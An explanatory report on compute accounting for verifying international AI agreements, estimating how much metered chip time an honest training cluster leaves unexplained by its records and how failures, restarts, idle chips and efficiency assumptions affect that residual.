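# How much unexplained compute an honest AI cluster shows

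## Why honest operators cannot explain all their compute

Compute accounting is a proposed method for checking how a known data center uses its AI chips. The operator, the company or state that runs the chips, declares what the chips were used for over some period. A verifier separately measures how much computing took place and checks whether the declared uses account for nearly all of it. If they do, little of that computing could have gone to a large secret project.

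Governments would want such a check for much the same reason they wanted inspections in nuclear arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states may have to forgo agreements they would otherwise want if they cannot tell whether the others comply. They favor checks on chips because chips are physical objects, and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also choose chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space, while high-end AI chips are fairly specialized and sit in large facilities.

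Even an honest operator will not be able to account for a cluster's compute exactly, because of how clusters run day to day.

### How a training cluster works

A cluster is a group of AI chips that share a fast network. The chips sit in servers, also called nodes, usually eight to a server. The usual unit of compute is the chip-hour, which can mean either one chip available for one hour or one chip active for one hour. The two counts can differ a good deal, so the type of chip-hour has to be stated.

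Engineers usually run large programs on the servers by submitting a job to a scheduler, software that manages a queue and assigns chips. The job request specifies the program and the number of chips it needs. Once enough servers are free, the scheduler reserves them, starts the program and releases the servers when the program ends. It also writes a job record, which lists the chips used, the start and end times, and the outcome. Such a record might show that one team used 800 chips from midnight until 2 p.m. and that the program then stopped with an error, but it does not show what the program computed.

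Some activity bypasses the scheduler. When a server malfunctions, staff take it out of the pool so the scheduler assigns it no new jobs, then run test programs on it directly. The chips may run at full power while the scheduler lists the server as unavailable.

Training a large model uses many servers at once. In each training step, the chips process different shares of the data and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They must then exchange and combine their results before the next step can begin. If one chip fails, the others wait for its results until the software times out and ends the job, so one fault can stop thousands of healthy chips. The waiting chips often draw well above idle power because their programs keep polling the network, so a power meter can register activity while the training makes no progress.

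Checkpoints limit how much work an interruption (any event, planned or not, that stops the run) destroys. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters and whatever else the program needs to resume. After an interruption, the program loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps done since it was saved. Those lost steps are called the rollback. Saving more often shortens the rollback, but each save also takes time.

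A single failure therefore leaves a job record that ends in an error, followed by a period of waiting and testing that may not be recorded at all. A second job record follows, and its program starts from an earlier point in the training than the first had reached.

### What a verifier would compare

The meaning of "compute accounting" has shifted. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used the term for estimating how much compute a cloud customer consumed. It describes a customer who rents a cluster for a set period as having a compute budget, which can go to one large training run, several small ones or serving a finished model to users. Baker and colleagues added a check on how the compute was used. Their verifier estimates how much compute a cluster supplied and then checks that declared uses account for approximately all of it, a comparison called reconciliation.

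Reconciliation covers only part of what an agreement would need. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals: confirming that declared uses happened as described, confirming that those uses obey the rules, establishing that known clusters had no large undeclared uses, and establishing that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere. Compute accounting serves the third subgoal, labeled 2A, but it depends heavily on the first, because an operator that could pass off secret training as serving customers would have accounts that still balanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) takes two of the subgoals, including 2A, as the design target for a device that logs all traffic into and out of a data center.

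Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an operator would argue that it has complied with an agreement. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, detailed enough for a verifier to repeat selected pieces of the work in a data center that both sides trust. The verifier can accept other chips on different evidence. For example, a group of chips with very limited network links to the outside cannot take part in a large training run, whatever else it does. Once the verifier has accepted as much chip time as it can, the operator argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Under this argument, records can be incomplete as long as the unverified chip time is small compared with what the forbidden project would need. Scher and Thiergart warn that the argument is often hard to make, partly because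 training programs routinely repeat calculations to save memory, so chips perform more operations than the declared work strictly needs.

Some of the data for such a registry already exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors review allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics at cloud companies. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and report that providers often collect technical data on servers and clusters to improve their services. They also found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. Billing records establish who had the chips and for how long, but a verifier would need to know more, because an invoice is correct whether the customer trained a model or left the servers idle.

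Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that totals are enough, because total training operations, or the split between training and serving, reveal little about whether an operator ran an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya's proposed system would therefore capture evidence of every workload, with resource accounting as a supporting defense. The objection is sound for rules about how models behave or who may use them, but it is weaker for a rule on large training runs, where the amount of compute is itself informative.

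### The residual

The residual is the part of metered compute that the operator's records do not explain over a stated period:

R = M − E

Here M is the compute inferred from independent meters, and E is the part of M that records explain. Both must cover the same chips and hours and use the same unit.

A hypothetical cluster of 1,000 chips in 125 servers has 24,000 available chip-hours in a day. A training run uses 800 chips until a fault stops it at 2 p.m. Staff run health checks until the run resumes at 3 p.m., and the chips are active for half of that hour. Another 160 chips serve a model to users all day, and the last 40 are under repair or being used by engineers who have logged in directly.

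| Activity | Metered active chip-hours (M) | Explained by records (E) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training until 2 p.m., 800 chips | 11,200 | 11,200 |
| Health checks before the restart | 400 | 0 |
| Training from 3 p.m., 800 chips | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Serving a model, 160 chips | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Testing repaired servers, 16 chips for 10 hours | 160 | 0 |
| Debugging outside the scheduler, 24 chips for 5 hours | 120 | 0 |
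| Total | 22,920 | 22,240 |

The residual is 680 chip-hours, or about 3 percent of the metered total. Nobody has cheated.

Lost compute is not the same as unexplained compute, and the example contains both. Suppose the last checkpoint before the fault dated from 1:30 p.m. The resumed run then had to repeat half an hour of work on 800 chips, so 400 chip-hours were lost. Those hours are not part of the residual because the first job record covers them. The idle half of the health-check hour was also lost, but it never entered M because the chips were inactive. Published figures on wasted training time therefore cannot stand in for the residual. Estimating the residual from them also requires the record coverage, which is the share of a given kind of compute use that the operator's records can explain.

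The amount of unexplained compute also depends on what counts as an explanation. If a verifier accepted only the calculations that produced the finished model, the repeated half hour would count as unexplained, and the unexplained total would rise to 1,080 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues describe three accounting methods that treat such cases differently.

Comparing only totals can also make the residual look smaller than it is. A job record usually covers every chip reserved for the job, even if some sat idle. If the verifier counted all those reserved hours as used, the surplus could cancel out unrecorded activity elsewhere in the building. Matching records to meters server by server and hour by hour avoids this.

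Most honest sources of unexplained compute are routine. Failed jobs may leave incomplete records, and restarts involve checks that belong to no job. New and repaired machines must pass stress tests, called acceptance tests, before staff put them into service. Technicians also look for silent data corruption, a fault in which a chip gives wrong results without an error message. Engineers debug programs, measure their speed and abandon experiments whose logs somebody later deletes.

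The noise floor is the unexplained compute that honest operators show, including both its average and its variation. A quiet day might leave very little unexplained, while a day with two major failures and a delivery of new servers might leave several times the usual amount. No operator appears to have published a measurement of its own noise floor, so any estimate has to combine measured losses with assumptions about how complete the records are.

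Baker and colleagues note that an honest operator may also be unable to explain some of its compute because its software is slow. To avoid being fooled, a verifier may assume that declared work ran very efficiently and so needed few chip-hours. An operator with slower software would have used more chip-hours than the verifier's formula allows, and could not account for the difference even with flawless records. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the efficiency that operators reach in practice, and offering technical help to those that lag behind.

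### Why both errors matter

The verifier has to decide how large a residual should raise an alarm, but it sees only a total that combines honest discrepancies with any secret work. With a threshold of 500 chip-hours a day, the operator in the example would face an accusation over a broken chip and some repairs. If the threshold were 2,000, the operator could have added 1,320 chip-hours of undeclared work that day without raising an alarm. That is equivalent to 55 chips running around the clock, or 5,500 in a cluster a hundred times larger if the residual and threshold grew in proportion.

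Frequent false alarms would wreck an agreement fairly quickly. Cankaya expects one to collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate breach. Heim and colleagues say that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high for software that guesses what kind of program a customer is running, when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current drawn by a single GPU and built a monitor to flag anything unlike the declared work. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest operation. One alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but if every chip in a 1,000-chip cluster raised false alarms at that rate, the verifier would get more than a hundred an hour.

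Kimpson also tested the monitor with a permitted activity, idling, left out of the reference recordings. The monitor was then in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle. Reconciliation adds up hours instead of comparing patterns of current, but it is open to the same mistake. A verifier that forgets to allow for repair tests will see a violation each time somebody repairs a server.

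Too much tolerance for unexplained compute makes cheating harder to deter. Cankaya assumes that a state will not cheat secretly if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If an operator can plausibly blame any anomaly on a malfunction, detection is much less of a deterrent. A generous allowance can also hide undeclared work. An operator that quietly improved its record-keeping could cut its honest residual from 3 percent to 1 percent and use the other 2 percent for something undeclared, without changing its reported figures.

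The safe tolerance depends on how much compute a violation needs, which may be falling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and concludes that checks on known facilities should hold up as that amount falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first. That seems right for the regime they have in mind, which includes cameras, on-site inspectors and the option of shutting a facility down, but it is too optimistic for reconciliation alone. The share of compute that an honest operator cannot explain does not shrink when algorithms improve, so the same 3 percent could support a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues accept this limit for sensors outside the chip, which they consider best suited to situations where a small undeclared fraction is not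 a major concern.

Cankaya proposes testing a verification system before relying on it, so that both sides know the typical false alarms and their causes, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate any other alarms. For compute accounting, the testing would include measuring how much compute an honest cluster leaves unexplained.

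## Decide what to count: chip-hours, energy or operations

The operator and the verifier have to agree on a unit before anyone can measure how much compute an honest cluster leaves unexplained. They could count chip time, electrical energy or arithmetic operations, and an incident that looks large in one unit may not show up in another.

*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) describes such an incident at Samsung SDS, a Korean IT company. Sixteen Nvidia B300 chips had been training a language model for about five hours when one ran out of data slightly before the others. It moved on to saving the checkpoint while the other fifteen were still waiting to combine their results, and the job hung for three hours. The hang used 48 chip-hours, the same as three hours of training. But each chip drew about 190 watts, compared with roughly 1,000 during training,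 so the hang used only about a fifth of the energy, and the chips performed almost no operations.

### What chips draw in different states

The table shows what one B300 chip adds to each count in an hour. The energy figures for idle, hung and training chips are calculated from Kim and colleagues' power measurements. The rows for dead servers and acceptance tests are assumptions.

| Activity | Available chip-hours | Active chip-hours | Energy | Operations |
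|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead server, switched off | 1, until the operator takes it off the inventory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle server | 1 | 0 | 0.135 kWh | 0 |
| Hung job | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the cutoff | 0.19 kWh | Almost none |
| Training steps later rolled back | 1 | 1 | 0.94–1.04 kWh | As many as in any other training |
| Acceptance test | 1 | 1 | Up to about 1.1 kWh, the chip's rated limit | Many, but none for a model |

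Hung jobs are hard to classify. The chip's utilization counter records only whether a program is running, so it can read 100 percent during a hang. Power readings easily distinguish a hang from training, but less easily from an idle chip. The Samsung hang adds 48 active chip-hours if the verifier counts any chip drawing more than 150 watts as active, and none if the cutoff is 300 watts.

The cutoff also has to suit the chip. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an H100, an older Nvidia chip, drew 72.5 watts on average when idle and about 695 watts when running Linpack, a standard supercomputer benchmark. Chips also draw more power with an inactive program loaded than when empty. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), Lei, Fernandez and colleagues recorded the power of 756 chips in an academic cluster every second for 31 days. One of them,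 an L40S, drew about 35 watts when empty and 110 watts with an inactive program loaded. In a separate test, power was still raised after more than half an hour of inactivity. Their energy figure for a B200 with an inactive program loaded works out at about 218 watts.

Chips may be inactive in this way for much of the time that job records cover. Lei and colleagues found that, in jobs lasting at least two hours, chips were active for 61 percent of the time and used 83 percent of the energy while active. They did little or no computing in the other 39 percent of the recorded hours. An academic cluster probably has more inactive time than a company's training cluster, but counting every reserved hour as used could still produce a large surplus.

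Some chips have no job at all. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports average utilization of 83 and 85 percent for two research clusters at Meta, which it nevertheless describes as fully loaded. At 83 percent, the larger cluster, with about 16,000 chips, has the equivalent of 2,700 standing unused around the clock. The operator would have to explain these if the verifier started from available chip-hours. If the verifier started from active chip-hours, it would exclude them once the meters had confirmed that they were idle. They would use only about 2 percent of the total energy, assuming that idle chips draw a tenth of full power, as the H100 does, and that busy ones run at full power.

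Some spare capacity is deliberate. Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight language model, on 6,144 chips, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The main job used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, and the other eight were spares that ran lower-priority work until they were needed. At that ratio, the run's 96 racks held another 768 chips. A verifier who compared the main job's record with the rack inventory would find 11 percent of the chips missing from the record, although other job records should account for many of them.

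### Assuming that declared work ran efficiently

The simplest of Baker and colleagues' three accounting methods counts active chip-hours and calculates how many of them the declared work should have needed. It relies on model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the number of operations a model strictly needs, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. The formula is:

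Chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

The assumed MFU is deliberately high, to keep an operator with fast software from hiding other work.

Reflection reached an MFU of 21 percent when Beam's pretraining was running steadily. Suppose a verifier assumed 40 percent, a reasonable figure given that Baker and colleagues say training commonly reaches around 50 percent. For every 1,000 chip-hours of honest, uninterrupted training, the formula would account for 21/40, or 525, and the other 475 would look like undeclared work.

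The calculation explains a smaller share of the chip-hours when it includes more of the run. Beam trained slowly for a while after each restart, which lowered the average MFU to 18 percent. That would explain 450 of every 1,000 chip-hours. In a later stage of training on very long texts, the MFU was 7.7 percent, enough to explain only 193. Part of that drop is probably because Reflection's count leaves out the operations in the model's attention mechanism. These were only about 2 percent of the total in pretraining, but their share usually grows with the length of the text.

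The published totals allow a rough check on the whole pretraining run. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With Reflection's peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second and an assumed MFU of 40 percent, the formula accounts for about 1.0 million chip-hours. The chips were available to the run for 3.2 million chip-hours, so two thirds of that time would be unexplained, although some of it was idle and would not count as active.

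Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Such models usually reach a lower MFU than models that use all of their parameters, so none of this reflects badly on Reflection. Beam shows that the honest shortfall Baker and colleagues warn about could leave a residual of nearly 50 percent, far more than failures or repairs would contribute.

Lowering the assumed MFU to 21 percent would remove the false alarm, but the operator could then use any efficiency improvement it kept secret to hide undeclared work. During Beam's development, Reflection replaced a single software routine and cut the time per training step by 10 percent. If an operator made such a change after the verifier had set the assumed MFU, each 1,000 chip-hours of declared work would take only 900, leaving 100 for undeclared work that the formula could not detect. Baker and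 colleagues suggest also checking the chips' power pattern, since a software change might alter it.

### Inferring operations from power

A verifier could instead try to count the operations themselves. Baker and colleagues propose measuring each chip's power over time and multiplying by its energy efficiency:

Total operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

Here P is power in watts and η is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. But η varies with the type of operation, the amount of memory traffic, the clock speed and the temperature, among other things.

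*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H100 reached its peak memory bandwidth at around 350 watts, half its usual limit. At that point it was doing far less arithmetic than it could. High power doesn't guarantee useful arithmetic either. Kim and colleagues' B300s drew at least 85 percent of their rated power while training, but their throughput works out to only about 29 percent MFU by Reflection's method.

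Differences between chips add to the error. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran the same models on B200 and B300 chips. With ResNet-50, an image classifier, the B200 processed 17.3 images per joule and the B300 only 7.6. A verifier that used the B200's efficiency to interpret the B300's power would infer 2.3 times as many operations as the chip had performed. With ViT-Large, an image model built more like a language model, the chips' efficiency differed by only 11 percent. Zand and colleagues suspect that immature software for the B300 causes part of the ResNet-50 gap. If so, a software update could change the correct conversion from energy to operations.

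Baker and colleagues think a verifier could model the relationship between power and operations fairly precisely for a given type of work. But the same power reading might correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training or serving a model. Unless the verifier knew which it was doing, an operator could report the lower number for each server and hide the difference. Metering a whole building would make the problem worse, because the verifier would also have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors.

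Even a perfect count of operations would not match the declared work, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. Training a model involves a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which uses intermediate results from the forward pass to work out how to change the parameters. In recomputation, the program discards some of those results and calculates them again. MFU ignores the repeated operations, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes them. The ratio between the two therefore converts declared operations into the number that the chips should have performed:

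Operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

A cautious verifier would set the ratio at 1, which allows no recomputation. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. With a ratio of 1, a third of the operations performed, or 5 × 10²⁴, would be unexplained. That is about one and a half times what Beam's entire pretraining needed. A ratio of 1.5 would explain all of the honest operator's operations, but another operator could avoid recomputation and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ to train a secret model.

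The right allowance for recomputation also varies within a single project. Reflection needed no recomputation in pretraining, but recomputed everything in its later reinforcement learning on long texts. The forward pass takes about a third of a training step's operations, so repeating all of it should multiply total operations by about 1.33. But when Kim and colleagues turned recomputation on, throughput fell from 53,000 to 33,000 tokens per second, so the same training would have taken 1.6 times as many chip-hours. A verifier therefore can't use the same recomputation allowance for operations and chip-hours.

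Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap the ratio or ban recomputation altogether, though a ban would substantially reduce efficiency. The problem largely disappears when a cluster only serves finished models, because serving has no backward pass, so HFU normally equals MFU.

### Matching physical signatures

The remaining method goes back to chip-hours but makes no assumption about efficiency. The verifier first establishes what a declared program looks like from outside, such as its pattern of power use or network traffic. It can run the program on similar chips that it trusts, or the operator can supply a model of the expected pattern. The verifier then accepts every chip-hour that fits:

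Chip-hours explained = chip-hours that show the expected signature of verified work

Slow software doesn't distort this count, because the reference pattern is just as slow. Beam's 1,000 chip-hours of steady training would count as 1,000. Steps later lost in a rollback would count too, since they look like any other training. Hangs, health checks and acceptance tests would not match unless the verifier had recorded examples of them. Kimpson's monitor raised a false alarm on an idle chip because it lacked recorded examples of idling.

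This method has a possible weakness, which Baker and colleagues treat as an open research question: an operator might squeeze the declared work into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, then use the hours it saved. Ordinary software updates may also force the verifier to record new patterns. Zand and colleagues compared two machines with identical B300 chips and found that one took 2.1 times as long to begin answering a request, because it ran a development version of the serving software.

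Active chip-hours are the most practical unit for measuring an honest cluster's residual. Schedulers already record jobs by chip and time, cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and most published failure figures are in hours. The main defect of chip-hours is that an hour at 200 watts counts the same as an hour at 1,000, so the verifier should keep power readings alongside the hours. If an operator attributes an hour to a hang but the chip drew 1,000 watts throughout, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. Counting operations makes more sense as an occasional audit of large declared runs, where the verifier can examine the program and determine its actual efficiency.

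### Lost compute and unexplained compute

The verifier can then sort metered chip time into four classes, by whether the operator kept the result and which records show the activity. The hypothetical 1,000-chip cluster described earlier had 22,920 active chip-hours in a day. If the repair staff log the tests they run, those hours divide as follows.

| Class | Example | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---:|
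| Kept and recorded | Training steps that survive, serving users | 21,840 |
| Wasted but recorded | Half an hour of training lost in the rollback | 400 |
| Absent from job records but shown by other records | Health checks and repair tests in maintenance logs | 560 |
| Shown by no record | Debugging by engineers who logged in directly | 120 |

If the verifier accepts maintenance logs as well as job records, the same cluster's residual falls from 680 chip-hours to 120. A sensible verifier would want some protection against invented maintenance entries before accepting the lower figure.

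Operators do not publish their losses in these classes. They publish efficiency metrics, which count different things under similar names. Reflection defines goodput as the time spent on steps that survive in the final training run, divided by the run's total duration. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues use the word for the productive work that a whole cluster completes per unit of time. For single runs they prefer the effective training time ratio (ETTR):

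ETTR = productive running time ÷ (time running + time waiting in the queue)

They do not count time as productive if the run spends it starting up again, repeating lost steps or saving checkpoints.

Google's measure is broader. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, define ML Productivity Goodput as the product of three ratios:

ML Productivity Goodput = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

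Scheduling goodput is the chip time during which jobs had all the chips they needed at once, divided by the fleet's total capacity. Runtime goodput is the share of that time that produced progress saved in a checkpoint. Program goodput is the time a program would ideally take at the chips' peak speed, divided by the time it actually took. If the three ratios were 95, 90 and 40 percent, their product would be 34 percent, and most of the shortfall would come from program goodput, which is closely related to MFU.

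| Loss | Reflection's goodput | Meta's ETTR | Google's ML Productivity Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with no job | No | No | Yes |
| Jobs waiting to start | Only after an interruption | Yes | Only if chips stand unused meanwhile |
| Restarts and rolled-back steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programs running below peak speed | No | No | Yes |

None of these metrics measures record-keeping. Job records might account for every chip-hour on a cluster with a productivity goodput of 34 percent, since slow programs leave records just as fast ones do, and an efficient cluster could have poor logs. The losses are also hard to separate. Kokolis and colleagues say they had no reliable way to track restart time, repeated steps and checkpoint overhead across Meta's clusters. This matters little if the verifier accepts job records, which cover all three, but it would be a serious problem under the assumed-efficiency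 method, where the operator would have to justify each slow or wasted hour.

A training run's goodput can make a cluster's losses look larger than they were, because it can count time the cluster spent on other work as lost. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days and had a goodput of 77 percent, so the run lost 23 percent of that time. About a third of the loss, 1.7 days, was time when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. If that other work left job records, none of it belongs in the residual.

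To estimate how much of a published loss belongs in the residual, the verifier has to correct for idle chips and for recorded activity:

Contribution to the residual = share of chip-hours lost × share of that time with chips active × (1 − record coverage)

Suppose health checks and restarts took 5 percent of a cluster's chip-hours, the chips were active for half of that time, and records covered 60 percent of the activity. The uncovered activity would then add 1 percent of available chip-hours to the unexplained total. Published data can often supply the share of chip-hours lost to health checks and restarts, and power measurements can help estimate how much of that time the chips were active. The share of activity that records cover is usually an assumption.

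## Estimate compute lost to failures and restarts

Several companies have reported how often their large training runs stop and how much time they lose. Much of that time isn't part of the residual, because the chips were idle or a job record covers them. To estimate how much is, it helps to follow one interruption from the first fault until the run is back at full speed.

### The stages of an interruption

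If a chip fails during a large training run and its program exits with an error message, software notices within about a minute, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Chinese company's clusters. If the program hangs instead, the other chips wait for its results until a timer runs out. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual limit as ten minutes, but at ByteDance it could be 30 or 60 minutes. ByteDance has since shortened the wait by checking its machines every few seconds, which reveals common hardware faults within a minute.

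Staff or software must then find the faulty machine. This took ByteDance 2 to 15 minutes when there was a clear error, but more than an hour and a half in one case where communication between the chips had silently stopped.

Next, software shuts down the surviving processes and replaces the bad server. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that this step took Meta up to five minutes if it returned every chip to the pool and asked for a new set, and much less time if it kept a few spare servers ready. The replacement servers may also have to download and install the training software. ByteDance took 768 seconds to resubmit a job on 16,384 chips after a code change, but 65 seconds when it left the machines and their software in place.

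The chips then have to reconnect with each other. At Meta this took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Each chip also has to load its part of the checkpoint. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program has to compile code and prepare data.

After restarting, the run repeats the steps it lost since the last checkpoint. If failures come at random times, these steps cover half the interval between checkpoints on average. The run may also be slow for a while after it restarts. During Beam's pretraining, Reflection found that the median restart took 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent.

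The next table shows what a verifier would probably see at each stage. The entries for idle, hung and training chips draw on Kim and colleagues' power measurements, and the other entries are inferences.

| Stage | Meter reading | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Hang, before anyone notices | Low power, though the utilization counter may read 100 percent | The original job record, still open |
| Finding the fault | Near idle, or high if staff run stress tests | Maintenance logs, if staff keep them |
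| Shutdown and replacement | Idle | The old job record closes and a new job waits |
| Reconnecting and loading the checkpoint | Slightly above idle | The new job record |
| Repeating lost steps | Full training power | The new job record, and a training log with repeated step numbers |
| Slow return to full speed | Probably below full power | The new job record, and a training log with slow steps |

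Unexplained active chip-hours can therefore arise mainly between the two job records, while staff test the machines. The length of this gap depends on how the operator restarts its runs, so two operators with identical failures could have different residuals. If the operator resubmits the whole job, several minutes may belong to no job. If it restarts the program in place, one job record stays open throughout and covers even the idle minutes.

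Requeued jobs can cause a larger error. On the research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied at Meta, the scheduler automatically resubmits a job after a failed health check and gives it the same job ID. A verifier that kept only the latest entry for each ID would not count the hours the job ran before the failure. For a job that had run for three hours on 16,384 chips, that would omit about 49,000 chip-hours of honest training.

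Power meters can help confirm that an interruption happened. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that power use across the data center can change by tens of megawatts when all the chips in a run wait, start or stop together. A verifier could compare the times of these swings with the operator's list of interruptions. This would work less well for small jobs, whose power use would be hard to pick out from the whole building's.

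### A formula for the loss

Kokolis and colleagues give a simplified formula for the effective training time ratio (ETTR) of a long run that spends little time in the queue:

ETTR ≈ [1 − N × r × (u + Δt/2)] ÷ (1 + w/Δt)

N is the number of servers, r is the number of failures per server per day, u is the time a restart takes, Δt is the time between checkpoints and w is the time that saving each checkpoint adds to the run. All times are in days. There are N × r failures per day, and each loses the run the time of one restart plus, on average, half a checkpoint interval of repeated work. The denominator accounts for the time spent saving checkpoints.

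The Daly-Young formula, named after two researchers who worked on the problem for earlier supercomputers, gives the checkpoint interval that roughly minimizes the combined cost of rollback and saving:

Δt = √(2w ÷ (N × r))

The larger of Meta's two research clusters had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. At that rate, a run on 2,048 servers with eight chips each, about the size of the Llama 3 cluster, would have 13.3 failures a day, or one every 108 minutes. If a restart takes 5 minutes and saving a checkpoint adds 10 seconds, the best checkpoint interval is about 6 minutes. Each failure then loses 5 minutes to the restart and an average of 3 minutes to repeated steps, so failures take up 7.4 percent of the run's time. Saving checkpoints adds 2.8 percent to the running time, so the ETTR is 0.926 ÷ 1.028, or about 90 percent.

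At 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days, the run would fail 4.7 times a day. The best interval would be about 10 minutes, and the ETTR would rise to about 95 percent. This failure rate is also realistic, since Meta's smaller research cluster had a rate of 2.34, and Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 for a later training job on about 32,000 chips.

| Loss | At 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days | Chip-hours a day | At 2.3 failures | Chip-hours a day |
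|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restarts | 4.5% | 17,700 | 1.6% | 6,300 |
| Rollback | 2.7% | 10,600 | 1.6% | 6,400 |
| Saving checkpoints | 2.7% | 10,600 | 1.6% | 6,400 |
| Total | 9.9% | 38,900 | 4.9% | 19,100 |

Saving checkpoints at the Daly-Young interval makes the compute lost to rollback equal to the compute lost to saving. Job records normally cover both, so only restarts should contribute to the residual. At the higher failure rate, that contribution should be well below 4.5 percent, because the chips are idle for part of each restart and records cover some of the time they are busy.

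The result is sensitive to the assumed times. Five minutes is quick for a restart and leaves out any long wait before the software detects a hang. If every failure began with a ten-minute timeout, the ETTR at the higher failure rate would fall from 90 to 81 percent. Checkpoint time matters even more. If each checkpoint blocked training for 5 minutes instead of 10 seconds, the ETTR would be only 70 percent, even at the best checkpoint interval. Ten seconds is reasonable for a modern system. On 16,384 chips, Wan and colleagues found that a conventional save blocked training for about 13 seconds, while ByteDance's method, which copies data in the background, blocked it for 0.02 seconds.

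Zhao and colleagues divide the loss into the same three parts. They calculate that a run that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes loses 19 percent of its useful compute, even if saving takes no time. Meta and another company had reported saving about that often. An estimate for an operator should therefore use its actual checkpoint interval, since the operator may not have chosen the best one.

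Kokolis and colleagues found their approximation accurate to within about 5 percent in simulations of jobs with up to 8,000 chips. It stops working when restarts take up a large part of the time between failures. For runs in which restarts dominate, *SPARe* (2026) gives another formula for the checkpoint interval:

Δt = w + √(w² + 2w × (time between failures + restart time))

In the example with 6.5 failures, this gives 379 seconds instead of 360, a negligible difference. If a run failed every 18 minutes and took 10 minutes to restart, the interval would be 194 seconds instead of 147.

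### What operators have reported

This table compares published runs. The last column gives interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, counting eight chips as one server. Meta reported the 2.3 figure, and the other rates are calculated from the published totals.

| Run | Year reported | Chips | Reported figure | What it measures | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, Google | 2023 | Not comparable | 97%, up from 85% | Effective training progress | – |
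| Llama 3, Meta | 2024 | 16,384 | Over 90% | Useful training time ÷ elapsed time | 3.8 unexpected, 4.2 in all |
| Three-month run, ByteDance | 2025 | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Productive training time ÷ total time | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5, Google | 2025 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93.4% | Time spent computing, including repeated steps | – |
| Recurring job, Meta | 2026 | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Effective training time | 2.3 |
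| Ordinary training, Meta | 2026 | About 100,000 | 44% | Calculated from a 10-minute stall every 18 minutes | 6.4 |
| Fault-tolerant training, Meta | 2026 | About 98,000 | 80% | Calculated from a measured 3-minute stall | 6.4 |
| Beam, Reflection | 2026 | 6,144 | 77.0%, or 92.3% after fixes | Time on steps that were kept ÷ total duration | 6.6 |

Llama 3 training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected and 47 planned. Wan and colleagues cite this run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of those, or one roughly every 4 hours. Estimates of lost compute should still use all 466 interruptions, because planned ones such as firmware upgrades also stop the chips.

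Dividing the lost time by the number of interruptions gives a rough average for the time lost to each. Llama 3's training run lost at most 17 minutes per interruption, and Meta's later job, on twice as many chips, lost between 5 and 8 minutes. ByteDance's automated system resolved 175 incidents during its three-month run, which comes to about 22 minutes each if productive time averaged 97 percent over the whole run. These averages include repeated steps, so the restarts themselves took less time.

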